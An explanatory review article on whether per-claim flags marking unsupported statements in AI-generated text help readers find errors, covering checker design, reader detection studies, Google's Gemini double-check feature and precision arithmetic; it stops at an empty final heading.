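# Do per-claim flags on generated text help readers find unsupported statements?

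## What is a per-claim flag, and what would count as helping?

A per-claim flag is a visible mark on one claim or one sentence of a text that an AI system wrote. It means that an automatic check found no support for those words, or found a source that conflicts with them. The flag leaves the wording alone and leaves the decision to the reader. For an invented example, suppose that someone asks a chatbot to describe a bridge from two documents, a county web page and an inspection schedule, and gets this:

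> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and is 412 metres long. It carries two lanes of traffic. **Workers closed it for eleven months in 1987 to replace the deck.** [no support found] The county inspects it every two years.

Neither document mentions a closure, so the third sentence has a flag. The last sentence has no flag, even though it contradicts the schedule, which sets an inspection every three years.

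A claim is a single checkable assertion. The first sentence above contains two claims, and the flagged sentence contains three: that workers closed the bridge in 1987, that the closure lasted eleven months, and that its purpose was a new deck. An unsupported statement is a claim that is not backed by the sources it should rest on. The base rate is the share of a text's claims that are unsupported, here four of seven, which is deliberately high for this example. The checker is the automatic system that decides where the flags go. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported statements that it flags, here three of four, or 0.75. It left the fourth, the inspection interval, unflagged, which is a missed error. A flag on the bridge's length, which the county page confirms, would have been a false flag. Specificity and precision both measure how well a checker avoids false flags. Specificity is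 the share of supported claims that it leaves unflagged, and precision is the share of its flags that mark unsupported claims.

### How a checker makes a flag

Researchers call the core of the procedure "decompose-then-verify". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) divides it into three modules, which split a sentence into claims, fetch evidence for each claim, and label each claim as supported or not. Showing flags on a screen also requires deciding where to set the threshold for flagging a claim and how to display the mark.

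The software first cuts the text into sentences, and a language model rewrites each sentence as a list of claims that can stand alone. "It carries two lanes" becomes "the Harrow Bridge carries two lanes", because a search needs the bridge's name. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one of them can change what the claim means. Deciding where one claim ends and the next begins still takes judgement. In *FActScore* (2023), human experts revised the lists of facts that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had drawn from generated text. They split the machine's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The checker's score also depends on whether claims or sentences are counted. On the bridge paragraph, the checker caught three of four unsupported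 claims but only one of two faulty sentences.

Next the software looks for evidence in a set of given documents, an encyclopedia or the web. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) breaks web pages into chunks, ranks them by relevance and keeps the top five. Sometimes a claim is flagged only because the search missed the evidence for it. Other claims are supported only by several passages together. In the worked example in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, the checker had to combine several chunks to find support for one claim, while no chunks supported another claim, that a trial includes priority email support. A checker that read one chunk at a time could easily mark both claims as unsupported.

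A verifier, usually another language model, then checks the claim against its evidence and assigns a label from a set that varies by system. One of the prompts in *Stick to What You Know* allows only "supported" and "not supported", but elsewhere the paper adds a third label, "not known", and leaves those claims out of its scores. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and counts only the first as support. Two verifiers can therefore assess a claim the same way but differ on whether to flag it.

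Many systems compute a score for each claim, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that multiplies each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and gives the claim the highest product as its score. A threshold, set beforehand on claims that a language model has labelled, determines which claims pass. The system removes the claims that fall short, but an interface could flag them instead. The score measures resemblance, and "inspects it every three years" closely resembles "inspects it every two years", so a checker that relied on resemblance alone could easily pass the error in the bridge paragraph. Raising the threshold would catch more errors but also flag more sound claims.

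A flag may appear as a colour, an underline or a short label, with or without the evidence behind it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface for researchers who question an AI system about scientific papers. It marks the claims in an answer that the papers do not support, and it also lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Flags on the existing text cannot show these omissions.

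### Unsupported is not the same as false

A checker can only compare a claim with sources. The Harrow Bridge may well have closed in 1987, and a local newspaper might prove it, but the two documents the chatbot had would still not support the sentence. A false claim can also pass as supported, as when the county page gives the wrong length and the claim repeats it.

Wikipedia's editors have long made this distinction. Their "citation needed" tag, in use since the mid-2000s and now on more than half a million pages, marks a statement that lacks a source. An editor who believes a statement is wrong should use a different tag, "dubious". (Editors are supposed to delete contentious unsourced claims about living people at once, rather than tag them.) Although a person places the "citation needed" tag, not a checker, its meaning is close to that of a "no support found" flag, because both mean that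 a source is missing, not that the statement is false.

Flags also often fail to distinguish claims that the sources contradict from claims that the sources don't address. A reader needs to correct the first kind and look up the second. Some research benchmarks separate the two. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, cite one that sorts statements into attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory.

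Sarkar and colleagues also argue that the label "supported" is too coarse. They gave four commercial systems a passage about a fictional company, which included the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for its revenue in the quarter. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote "revenue" where the passage had "total revenue", assuming that the person asking meant the same thing by both. A checker that only labels claims as supported or unsupported would pass all four answers. No single passage can settle whether the company is doing well, because somebody first has to decide what "doing well" means. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a reader who sees the label "supported" may stop asking how the source supports the claim. They make this argument in a workshop paper and report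 no experiment testing it, but it is relevant to any design that marks supported sentences as well as unsupported ones.

### Flags and confidence cues

A confidence cue looks much like a flag, but it shows the model's confidence in its own words and doesn't involve checking them against a source. It comes either from the probability the model gave each word or from a phrase such as "I'm not certain". A model can give a high probability to an invented closure in 1987 and a low one to a correct figure that is rare in its training text.

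Most experiments in which people read marked AI text tested confidence cues, so their results are indirect evidence about flags. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, reviewing that work, cite one laboratory study in which expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong) and another in which confidence highlighting helped people catch errors. They also cite a study in which word-level uncertainty marks reduced overreliance but often slowed readers down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the answer. Some of this should carry over to flags, because a highlighted sentence draws the eye whatever produced the highlight. But flags will fall on different sentences than confidence cues do, and a flag can offer the reader something to open and read, which a bare probability cannot.

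### Google's double-check button

Google released per-claim marks to the public on 19 September 2023 in Bard, the chatbot it renamed Gemini the following February. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) explains that when users clicked the "G" icon under an answer, Bard evaluated whether content on the web substantiated it. Users could then click highlighted phrases to read supporting or contradicting material. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* presents the feature as an example of good design and lists the steps shown on screen: "Searching on Google", "Evaluating Gemini's statements" and "Preparing results".

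Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* reported that the sentences turned green or brown at launch; Google later called the second colour orange. The headline presents the colours as the AI doubting itself, and Microsoft also wrote that they express uncertainty. The colours came from a web search, so both descriptions fit a confidence cue better than they fit this feature.

In March 2026, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* defined green as meaning that Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange was used both when Search had found content likely to be different and when it had found nothing relevant. Sentences were left uncoloured if they made no factual claim, but also if Google lacked the information to evaluate them.

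Google also warned in its *Gemini Apps FAQ* that, for statements marked green, the web content shown as similar might contradict the answer or be inaccurate itself. The links were not the answer's own sources, because the double-check compared a finished answer with whatever Search found afterwards. The launch entry in Google's *Release Notes* cautions that the links do not imply that those pages informed Bard's response.

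The button then became harder to find, and later disappeared from Google's help text. In May 2024 Google told users to click an icon directly under the response; by March 2026 the instructions began with a "More" menu. By October 2026 the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which explains the links to sources and has no section on double-checking. Google most likely withdrew the feature between March and October 2026, but the page gives no reason or date, and Google's release notes from late September 2025 to the end of July 2026 don't announce a removal. Google's announcements and help pages don't show whether people who pressed the button caught more errors.

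### What helping means

Flags help if readers who see them find more of the unsupported statements than they would find in the same text, in the same time, without flags. Four shares decide the matter:

- s, the checker's sensitivity;
- a, the share of correctly flagged errors that the reader acts on;
- u, the share of missed errors that the reader still finds;
- b, the share of all errors that the reader finds without flags in the same time.

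With flags, the reader finds s·a of the errors because of the marks and (1 − s)·u in spite of their absence. Flags raise detection only if

**s·a + (1 − s)·u > b**

The values in this example are illustrative, not measured. An unaided reader finds 30% of errors (b = 0.30). If the checker catches 70% of errors, and the reader acts on 80% of the correct flags but finds only 10% of the errors the checker missed (u = 0.1), detection is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, nearly double the unaided rate. If the checker catches only 30% of errors and the reader acts on 60% of the correct flags, with u unchanged, detection is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is worse than with no flags.

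The loss in the second case comes entirely from u. If the reader had still found 30% of the missed errors, as before, the total would have been 0.39 and the same weak checker would have helped. In research on alarms, compliance means acting when an alert appears, and a measures this. Reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no alert, and it pushes u below the rate at which the reader would have found those same errors unaided. As long as a is larger than u, flags help only if s exceeds (b − u)/(a − u). To break even, the checker needs a sensitivity of about 0.29 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. A fall in u raises the sensitivity needed, provided that readers act on flags more often than they find errors alone.

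The errors that a checker misses may be subtle ones that an unaided reader would mostly miss too, so a low u does not by itself show that flags made anyone careless. To test for that, an experiment has to compare how often readers catch the same unflagged errors with and without flags elsewhere in the text.

The formula also leaves out wrongly rejected claims and the reader's time. A checker that flagged every sentence would have a sensitivity of 1, but a reader who followed it would reject every correct claim along with every error. So an experiment has to count the correct claims that readers reject as well as the errors they find. It also has to measure time, because readers may open a source for each flag, and a reader who finds more errors in twice the time might have found just as many by spending that time without flags. The harm from deleting a correct sentence depends on the text.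 It is a nuisance in a holiday itinerary, but dangerous in a discharge summary if the sentence records a drug allergy.

Measuring all this requires a text in which the experimenters already know which claims are unsupported. Many studies measure something easier, usually trust. In the *PaperTrail* experiment, 26 researchers edited AI-written scholarly text, once with the claim-by-claim interface and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the system significantly less with the new interface, but the amount of text they changed did not differ significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this partly to the mental effort of the task. People can therefore distrust a text without correcting it. The amount of editing is also only a rough measure of how many errors people detect, because changing "two years" to "three years" can correct an error in a few keystrokes, while rewriting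 a whole text for style can leave every error in place.

Preference has a similar weakness, since readers may like an interface because it makes a text feel checked. Agreement with the AI is even more misleading, because accepting an unsupported claim counts the same as accepting a supported one. Suppose a text has 100 claims, ten of them unsupported. A reader who rejects exactly those ten agrees with the AI on 90 claims. So does a reader who misses all ten and rejects ten supported claims instead.

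## How many unsupported statements do readers find on their own?

Flags have to improve on b, the share of errors a reader finds without them in the same time. Even an excellent checker can add little if b is 0.9, but a poor one may still be worth having if b is 0.1. Studies have measured b directly for short answers and for one worked engineering problem. For long reports, the estimate has to rely on older research into how people skim and search for rare things.

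### Skimming

People who have more text than time read some parts and skip others. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) describe this as a kind of foraging. Readers keep a running sense of how much they are getting from a passage, and when that drops below a threshold, they jump to the start of the next passage, probably the next paragraph. Readers in a hurry set a higher threshold, so they leave each passage sooner.

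In one experiment on skimming, 32 students each skimmed one magazine article and read half of another at normal speed, with a little over five minutes for each. The articles, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit disorder, were just over 3,000 words long. Reading a whole article in that time would have required 600 words a minute, and normal reading speed is about 225. The students then judged whether 54 statements agreed with the article. They remembered the important ideas better after skimming than after reading half the text. Skimming gave no significant advantage for minor details or for conclusions they had to infer.

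A second experiment compared skimmers with a group who saw only the first half or only the second half of every paragraph, with the rest covered by rows of Xs. The skimmers did not remember significantly more than this group. Eye-tracking showed that the skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, and more time on paragraphs near the top of the page and on early pages. However, Duggan and Payne's *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of the same eye movements, found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that doing so improved their memory of the text.

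Neither paper tested whether skimmers notice errors, but the foraging account suggests why they might not. Readers leave a passage when it starts to yield less information, and an invented fact seems as informative as a true one. "Workers closed it for eleven months in 1987 to replace the deck" is specific, grammatical and apparently informative, so nothing in it prompts the reader to slow down. Readers can also miss an error because they never reach it. In the bridge paragraph, the wrong inspection interval is in the last sentence, where a skimmer could easily miss it.

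Skimmers in the first experiment were also more inclined than half-text readers to answer "true", whether the statement was true or false. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimming may leave people with a less complete understanding of a text than they think. The difference in "true" answers did not appear in the second experiment, so it is weak evidence that skimming makes people credulous.

### Rare errors

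Most claims in a usable AI-written report are supported, and a reader who checks ten sentences and finds nothing wrong has some reason to check the eleventh less carefully. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search experiments, where people look at hundreds of displays and say whether each one contains a target. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target was there. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in the share of targets missed as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect.

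Detection keeps falling as targets get rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that the detection rate followed the logarithm of the target's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The radiologists in the clinic missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did.

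Whether any of this applies to prose depends on why people miss rare targets. Of the several reasons researchers have proposed, the usual one is that people stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that observers who seldom find anything inspect less of each display before they answer "absent", and they never look at many of the targets they miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. Both explanations would carry over to reading fairly well, because someone reading a report can stop checking early or let their mind wander as easily as someone searching a display.

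*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) also reports that observers speed up when targets are rare, but it found that letting them correct their answers readily reduced misses. If many misses are slips by people answering in a rhythm, rarity should cause fewer misses in reading, because readers don't have to press a key after each sentence and can always go back, though they must first suspect that there is a reason to.

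Reading a report also differs from searching a picture because an unsupported sentence looks like its neighbours. A baggage screener can recognise a knife by sight, but a reader has to compare the sentence with a source or with memory. The low-prevalence effect has been found with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and X-rayed bags, none of which requires judging whether a sentence is true. It is reasonable to expect that readers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the jump from 7% to 30% is not an estimate of how much larger.

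### Judging short answers

The most useful direct figures come from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which reports an online experiment with 419 adults in the United States. The researchers took general questions from a public test set and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. For example, where the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle fabrication changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the blatant one changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies. The researchers checked the correct answers by hand against other sources.

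Each participant read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Rating a wrong answer 1 or 2 counted as detecting the error, and "unsure" counted as a miss. Without any warning, participants detected 25% of the subtle errors and 48% of the blatant ones.

Readers detected subtle errors less often than if they had clicked at random, which would score 40% because two of the five ratings count as detection. Even so, their average ratings put the answers in the right order, with 3.98 for correct answers, 3.29 for subtly wrong ones and 2.56 for blatantly wrong ones. Readers were inclined to believe what they read, and a small fabrication lowered their rating but usually not enough to count as detection. This matters for flags because a reader with a faint doubt may need only a small push to act on it.

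About half of the participants saw the same answers with a general warning, modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." This group detected 32% of the subtle errors and 57% of the blatant ones. Their ratings of correct answers did not change significantly, so the warning did more than make people suspicious of everything. The warning also made them click "dislike" more often on wrong answers, but it had no significant effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share".

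A one-sentence general warning that didn't identify the wrong answers therefore raised detection by six to nine percentage points. If an experiment on flags gives one group flagged text and another group unflagged text, some of the difference in detection may come from telling the first group that errors exist. A fairer comparison would give both groups the general warning. Warnings may well become less effective once people see them every day, but an experiment that lasts about 15 minutes can't test this.

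These readers had to rely on what they already knew. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), some of them got evidence. The 560 participants each judged nine answers, again in equal thirds, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. A second saw the top three Google results for each question beside the answer, and a third ran a search themselves, starting from a query that the researchers had typed in. The study reports average ratings, not the share of errors detected. Since both experiments used a five-point scale, their ratings can stand side by side:

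| Experiment and condition | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Blatant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024, general warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025, search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025, readers ran the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results helped participants with both kinds of error. Whether participants ran the search themselves made no significant difference to how they rated wrong answers, but those who did rated correct answers higher. The improvement from search results was modest given how good the evidence was. The results contained at least one correct answer to the question in about 91% of cases, yet the average rating of a subtly wrong answer stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so many participants leaned towards accepting a wrong answer even when the results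 included a correct one. They may not have read the results closely, or they may have decided that the discrepancy was too small to matter, and the ratings don't show which.

Participants without search results were less confident when judging subtle errors (3.53 out of 5) than when judging correct answers (3.91). They again seem to have doubted the errors without rejecting them. Participants who got search results, by either route, had a lower opinion of the AI system afterwards.

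Errors in the 2025 experiment were also more convincing. Without help, readers rated subtle errors 3.66, up from 3.29 in 2024, and blatant errors 3.01, up from 2.56, while correct answers stayed at 3.98. Newer models may write more plausible falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the prompts that produced the errors, so either change could explain the higher ratings. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones. If current models' errors are subtler still, readers probably detect a smaller share of them than the 2024 rates suggest.

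### Looking for errors that are known to be there

Students in a power-engineering course did better, under conditions that favoured them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 of them examined a solution by ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to a problem they were studying. The solution contained three errors, and finding them counted towards a grade. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 out of a possible 90, or 56%.

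Students varied widely around the average. If every student had had the same 56% chance of finding each error, independently of the other errors, about five of the 30 would have found all three and two or three would have found none. Instead, eleven found all three and seven found none. Either some students could follow the problem and others couldn't, or finding one error led to the next. An average b of 0.56 could therefore describe a class in which some readers hardly need flags and others find nothing without them.

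Solving a problem independently is normally a good way to check a model's answer, but it fails when the reader and the model make the same mistake. One student solved a problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) examined how students describe AI errors. Students reported that they could catch made-up references and wrong facts, which are easy to look up. Flawed reasoning was harder to catch because spotting it takes knowledge of the subject, which novices are least likely to have. Since students can't report errors they never noticed, their accounts are better evidence of which errors they catch than of how many.

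Learners also miss errors for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, summarise earlier work in which learners often engaged only shallowly with a chatbot and failed to detect its errors. The reasons they list are too much trust, too much to take in at once, and a preference for finishing the task over learning from it. The last reason also applies well outside classrooms, because someone who asks for a report usually wants to use it, and checking it is a separate task.

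### From short answers to long reports

Unaided detection rates in these experiments ranged from about 25%, for subtle errors in short answers, to 56%, for students looking for errors in a single solution. The kind of error explains much of this range, since the same readers caught nearly twice as many blatant fabrications as subtle ones. The 30% used earlier to illustrate the formula for b is plausible for a general reader and a short text, but it may be too high if the errors are subtle.

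For a long report, b is probably lower. It helps to split it into two parts, the share of the errors that the reader actually reads and the share of those that the reader recognises:

**b = (share of errors read) × (share of those recognised)**

Participants in the short-answer experiments read nearly all the sentences that contained errors. In the 2024 study, they spent about 13 minutes on 18 answers, or about 43 seconds on each, including the time to rate it, and they had little reason to skip anything. The 25% and 48% therefore mostly measure how often readers recognise an error they have read. Someone skimming a 3,000-word report skips much of it. If that reader reads 60% of the sentences that contain errors and recognises errors at the 25% rate for subtle ones, then b, the share of errors found unaided, is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The 60% is invented for the example, but any share below 100%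 lowers b.

Recognition is probably also lower in real reports than in both of Nahar's experiments, where two-thirds of the answers were wrong and each came with a question about its accuracy. Readers of a report with three unsupported claims in a hundred get much less practice at finding errors and no prompt to look for them. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, it lowers b further.

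Readers of reports have some advantages. A long report can contradict itself, and a reader who remembers the earlier statement may notice. People who commission reports often know the subject better than a random sample of adults knows the answers to general questions. They may also have the sources to hand. Nahar's participants in 2024 had to recognise that an answer was false, whereas a reader with the county's inspection schedule open can see that "every two years" is wrong without knowing anything about bridges. But the reader has to open the schedule and check that particular claim, out of all the claims in the report that might need checking.

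<!-- Note for the editor: the doctors' message study (Biro and colleagues, 2025) is left out. The research tool refused the paper's page as not to be used, and it is unclear whether the refusal also covers the study's results as given in the PcMED Project summary. If it does not, the study belongs after the evidence on students, and the range of detection rates should be revised to include it. -->

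## How often is a flag right?

Looking up a flagged claim takes the reader time whether the flag is right or wrong. A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on the text as well as the checker. Even an accurate checker produces mostly false flags if nearly every claim in the text is supported.

### The arithmetic

If a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 3% of a report's 200 claims are unsupported, it flags about five of the six unsupported claims. It also flags about 19 of the 194 supported ones, so only about 20% of its flags are right. If 20% of the claims are unsupported, the same checker flags 32 of the 40 unsupported claims and 16 of the 160 supported ones, so 67% of its flags are right.

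With p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the calculation is:

**precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − c))**

Here p·s is the share of all claims that are correctly flagged, and (1 − p)·(1 − c) is the share that are falsely flagged. When p is small, almost all claims are supported and could be falsely flagged, so specificity affects precision more than sensitivity does. At a base rate of 3%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% improves precision only from 20% to 24%. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% instead cuts false flags from about 19 to about four per 200 claims and raises precision to about 55%.

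More than half of the flags are right only if p/(1 − p) is larger than (1 − c)/s, where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, s is the checker's sensitivity and c is its specificity. For the checker with 90% specificity, this requires more than 11% of the claims in a text to be unsupported. With 98% specificity, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows three settings of an invented checker's cut-off on the 200-claim report with six unsupported claims.

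| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags | 50% | 99% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 61% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 5 | 19 | 1 | 20% |
| Many flags | 95% | 70% | 6 | 58 | 0 | 9% |

The right setting depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Someone checking a discharge summary might accept 58 false flags to avoid missing one wrong dose. That only works if they look up all 64 flagged claims, and people may stop responding to flags that are usually wrong.

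Rewording a model's instructions can also have the same effect as changing its threshold. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. A language model proposed possible errors in the notes, and a panel of models decided which ones to uphold. The researchers then had one of the panel's models judge 1,295 of the proposed errors again, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any proposed error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 28% to 97%. Under the lenient instruction, the model still upheld every proposed error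 it had upheld under the strict one, so the new wording worked like a lower threshold.

Two clinicians then judged samples of the strict panel's findings without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. One, a co-author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in their sample. The samples also contained 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all of them genuine too. Either the strict instruction made the panel reject real errors, or clinicians who are asked to check a flag tend to accept it, in which case the agreement rates would overstate the panel's precision. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Any study that estimates precision by showing people flagged items risks the same overstatement.

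### How much current text is unsupported

Measured base rates of unsupported claims vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The highest comes from long research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied reports by "deep research" systems, which search for material and combine it into an answer of many pages. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The rate across all claims in such reports is probably lower, because the researchers chose important and risky claims and counted a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it was.

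The labels are also uncertain. Specialists with PhD-level training who worked alone on reports in their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds of reviewing automatic checkers' verdicts and evidence. A base rate estimated from one expert's first reading could therefore be quite inaccurate.

In the scribe census, 31.3% of clinical notes had at least one verified failure. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a real patient record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. These rates are per note and include omissions, so they can't be used as p in the formula. Fox and colleagues cite a per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, in whose study 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. The per-note and per-sentence rates are compatible. If each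 sentence in a 30-sentence note independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of such notes will contain at least one.

The rates for comments in peer reviews of scientific papers fall between these. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that 4.8% of comments on natural language processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers contained a factual error about the paper. People wrote most of the comments. Of the 405 AI-written comments on language-processing papers, 30 (7.4%) contained such an error.

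About 11% of the flags from the checker in the first example, which has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would be correct at the rate of unsupported statements for clinical sentences, compared with 75% at the rate for research reports.

### How accurate checkers are

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on the same 621 claims. They published each checker's accuracy and its precision and recall for supported claims, which are enough to calculate approximate values for flags. The last two columns show the formula's results at the 27% base rate and at 3%.

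| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 27% | Precision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 80% | 41% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-Researcher, with GPT-4.1 | 25% | 99% | 89% | 41% |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 80% | 92% | 79% | 23% |

SAFE judges each claim on the snippets returned by a web search. Checkers of this type often treat a claim as unsupported when the search fails, which explains why SAFE flags 59% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher, an agent for writing research reports, tends to accept a claim when it finds material on roughly the same topic. It raises few false flags but misses about three-quarters of the errors. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the report for context, summarises the documents it finds and then queries each one in detail.

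DeepFact-Eval comes close to the checker assumed in the first example, so that assumption was fair for a strong 2026 system. It is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report of 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut that to about $42 but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. The precision figures at 3% assume that a checker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same on cleaner text, which the researchers didn't test. The 621 test claims included 120 planted errors, and natural errors may be harder or easier to catch.

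Studies often report a checker's accuracy as a single agreement rate. For example, Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Such a rate can mislead about checkers, just as it can about readers. If 3% of the statements in a text are unsupported, a checker that never flags anything still agrees with a perfect reader on 97% of the statements.

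#### Cardiology guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports the most thorough audit of actual flags. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about four European guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with five retrieved passages and flagged those it judged to contradict the guideline. The researchers ran everything three times with each of four search set-ups and audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking.

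Depending on the search set-up, 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags marked a claim that contradicted the guideline. Of all 606 flags, 284 were right in this sense and 235 were plain mistakes by the checker. In another 50 cases the claim was correct according to some other source, and in 37 it followed a different version of the guideline. If a flag meant only "no support found in this guideline", the same flags would arguably be right about those 87 claims too, which would raise precision to 61%.

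A physician who had not seen any model's verdict reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five wrong. Eleven of the 100 were chosen because a second model had disputed them, and these were wrong much more often than the rest. After correcting for this selection, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

The reported miss rate of 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, not the share of errors that the checker missed. The checker accepted 14,274 claims over all runs, so 3.2% amounts to about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it flagged correctly. On those counts, about 5% of all claims were wrong, and the checker accepted about 98% of the correct claims (its specificity) but flagged only about 39% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity). The central estimate is therefore that most errors passed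 without a flag, although the interval is wide enough to allow a sensitivity anywhere between 23% and 75%.

Which errors got flagged also depended partly on chance. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors that a search set-up caught were flagged in only one of its three runs, so someone who checks the same answer twice may see different flags. Claims flagged under all four search set-ups were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged under only one.

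#### Peer-review comments

Song and colleagues designed their checker to use little compute. A large language model rewrites each review comment as a few explicit statements without access to the paper, and a smaller model scores each statement against the paper. The comment's score is that of its lowest-scoring statement. On language-processing papers, a randomly chosen wrong comment scored lower than a randomly chosen correct one 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the version. The checker therefore ranked comments better than the 50% expected by chance, but far from reliably.

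In a simulation, the researchers flagged the most suspicious 5% of comments. These contained errors two to three times as often as comments picked at random. Since 4.8% of all comments had an error, roughly 10% to 14% of the flags would be right. The researchers also simulated an area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Among papers with at least one erroneous comment, the three included an error in 40% of cases. When GPT-5.5 read the whole paper and judged the comments directly, the figure was 29%. Nobody read the flagged comments, so the 40% doesn't measure how often a reader would recognise the error.

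Three annotators traced 50 of the checker's false alarms on these papers to their causes. In 58% of them, the rewriting had added to the reviewer's words, made them vaguer or made them refer to the wrong thing, so the smaller model correctly rejected a claim the reviewer had never made. Splitting text into claims can therefore cause false flags before the claims are checked against any evidence.

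Combining several claims under one flag creates more false alarms. If a checker leaves 90% of supported claims unflagged and marks a sentence whenever any claim in it fails, a sentence with three supported claims goes unflagged only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), if the mistakes are independent. Song and colleagues saw this effect when they substituted MiniCheck, an existing fact-checking model that wrongly rejected many more individual statements than the checker it replaced. With about three statements per comment, the false alarms accumulated and the ranking fell to 54%, close to chance.

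### Errors that checkers miss

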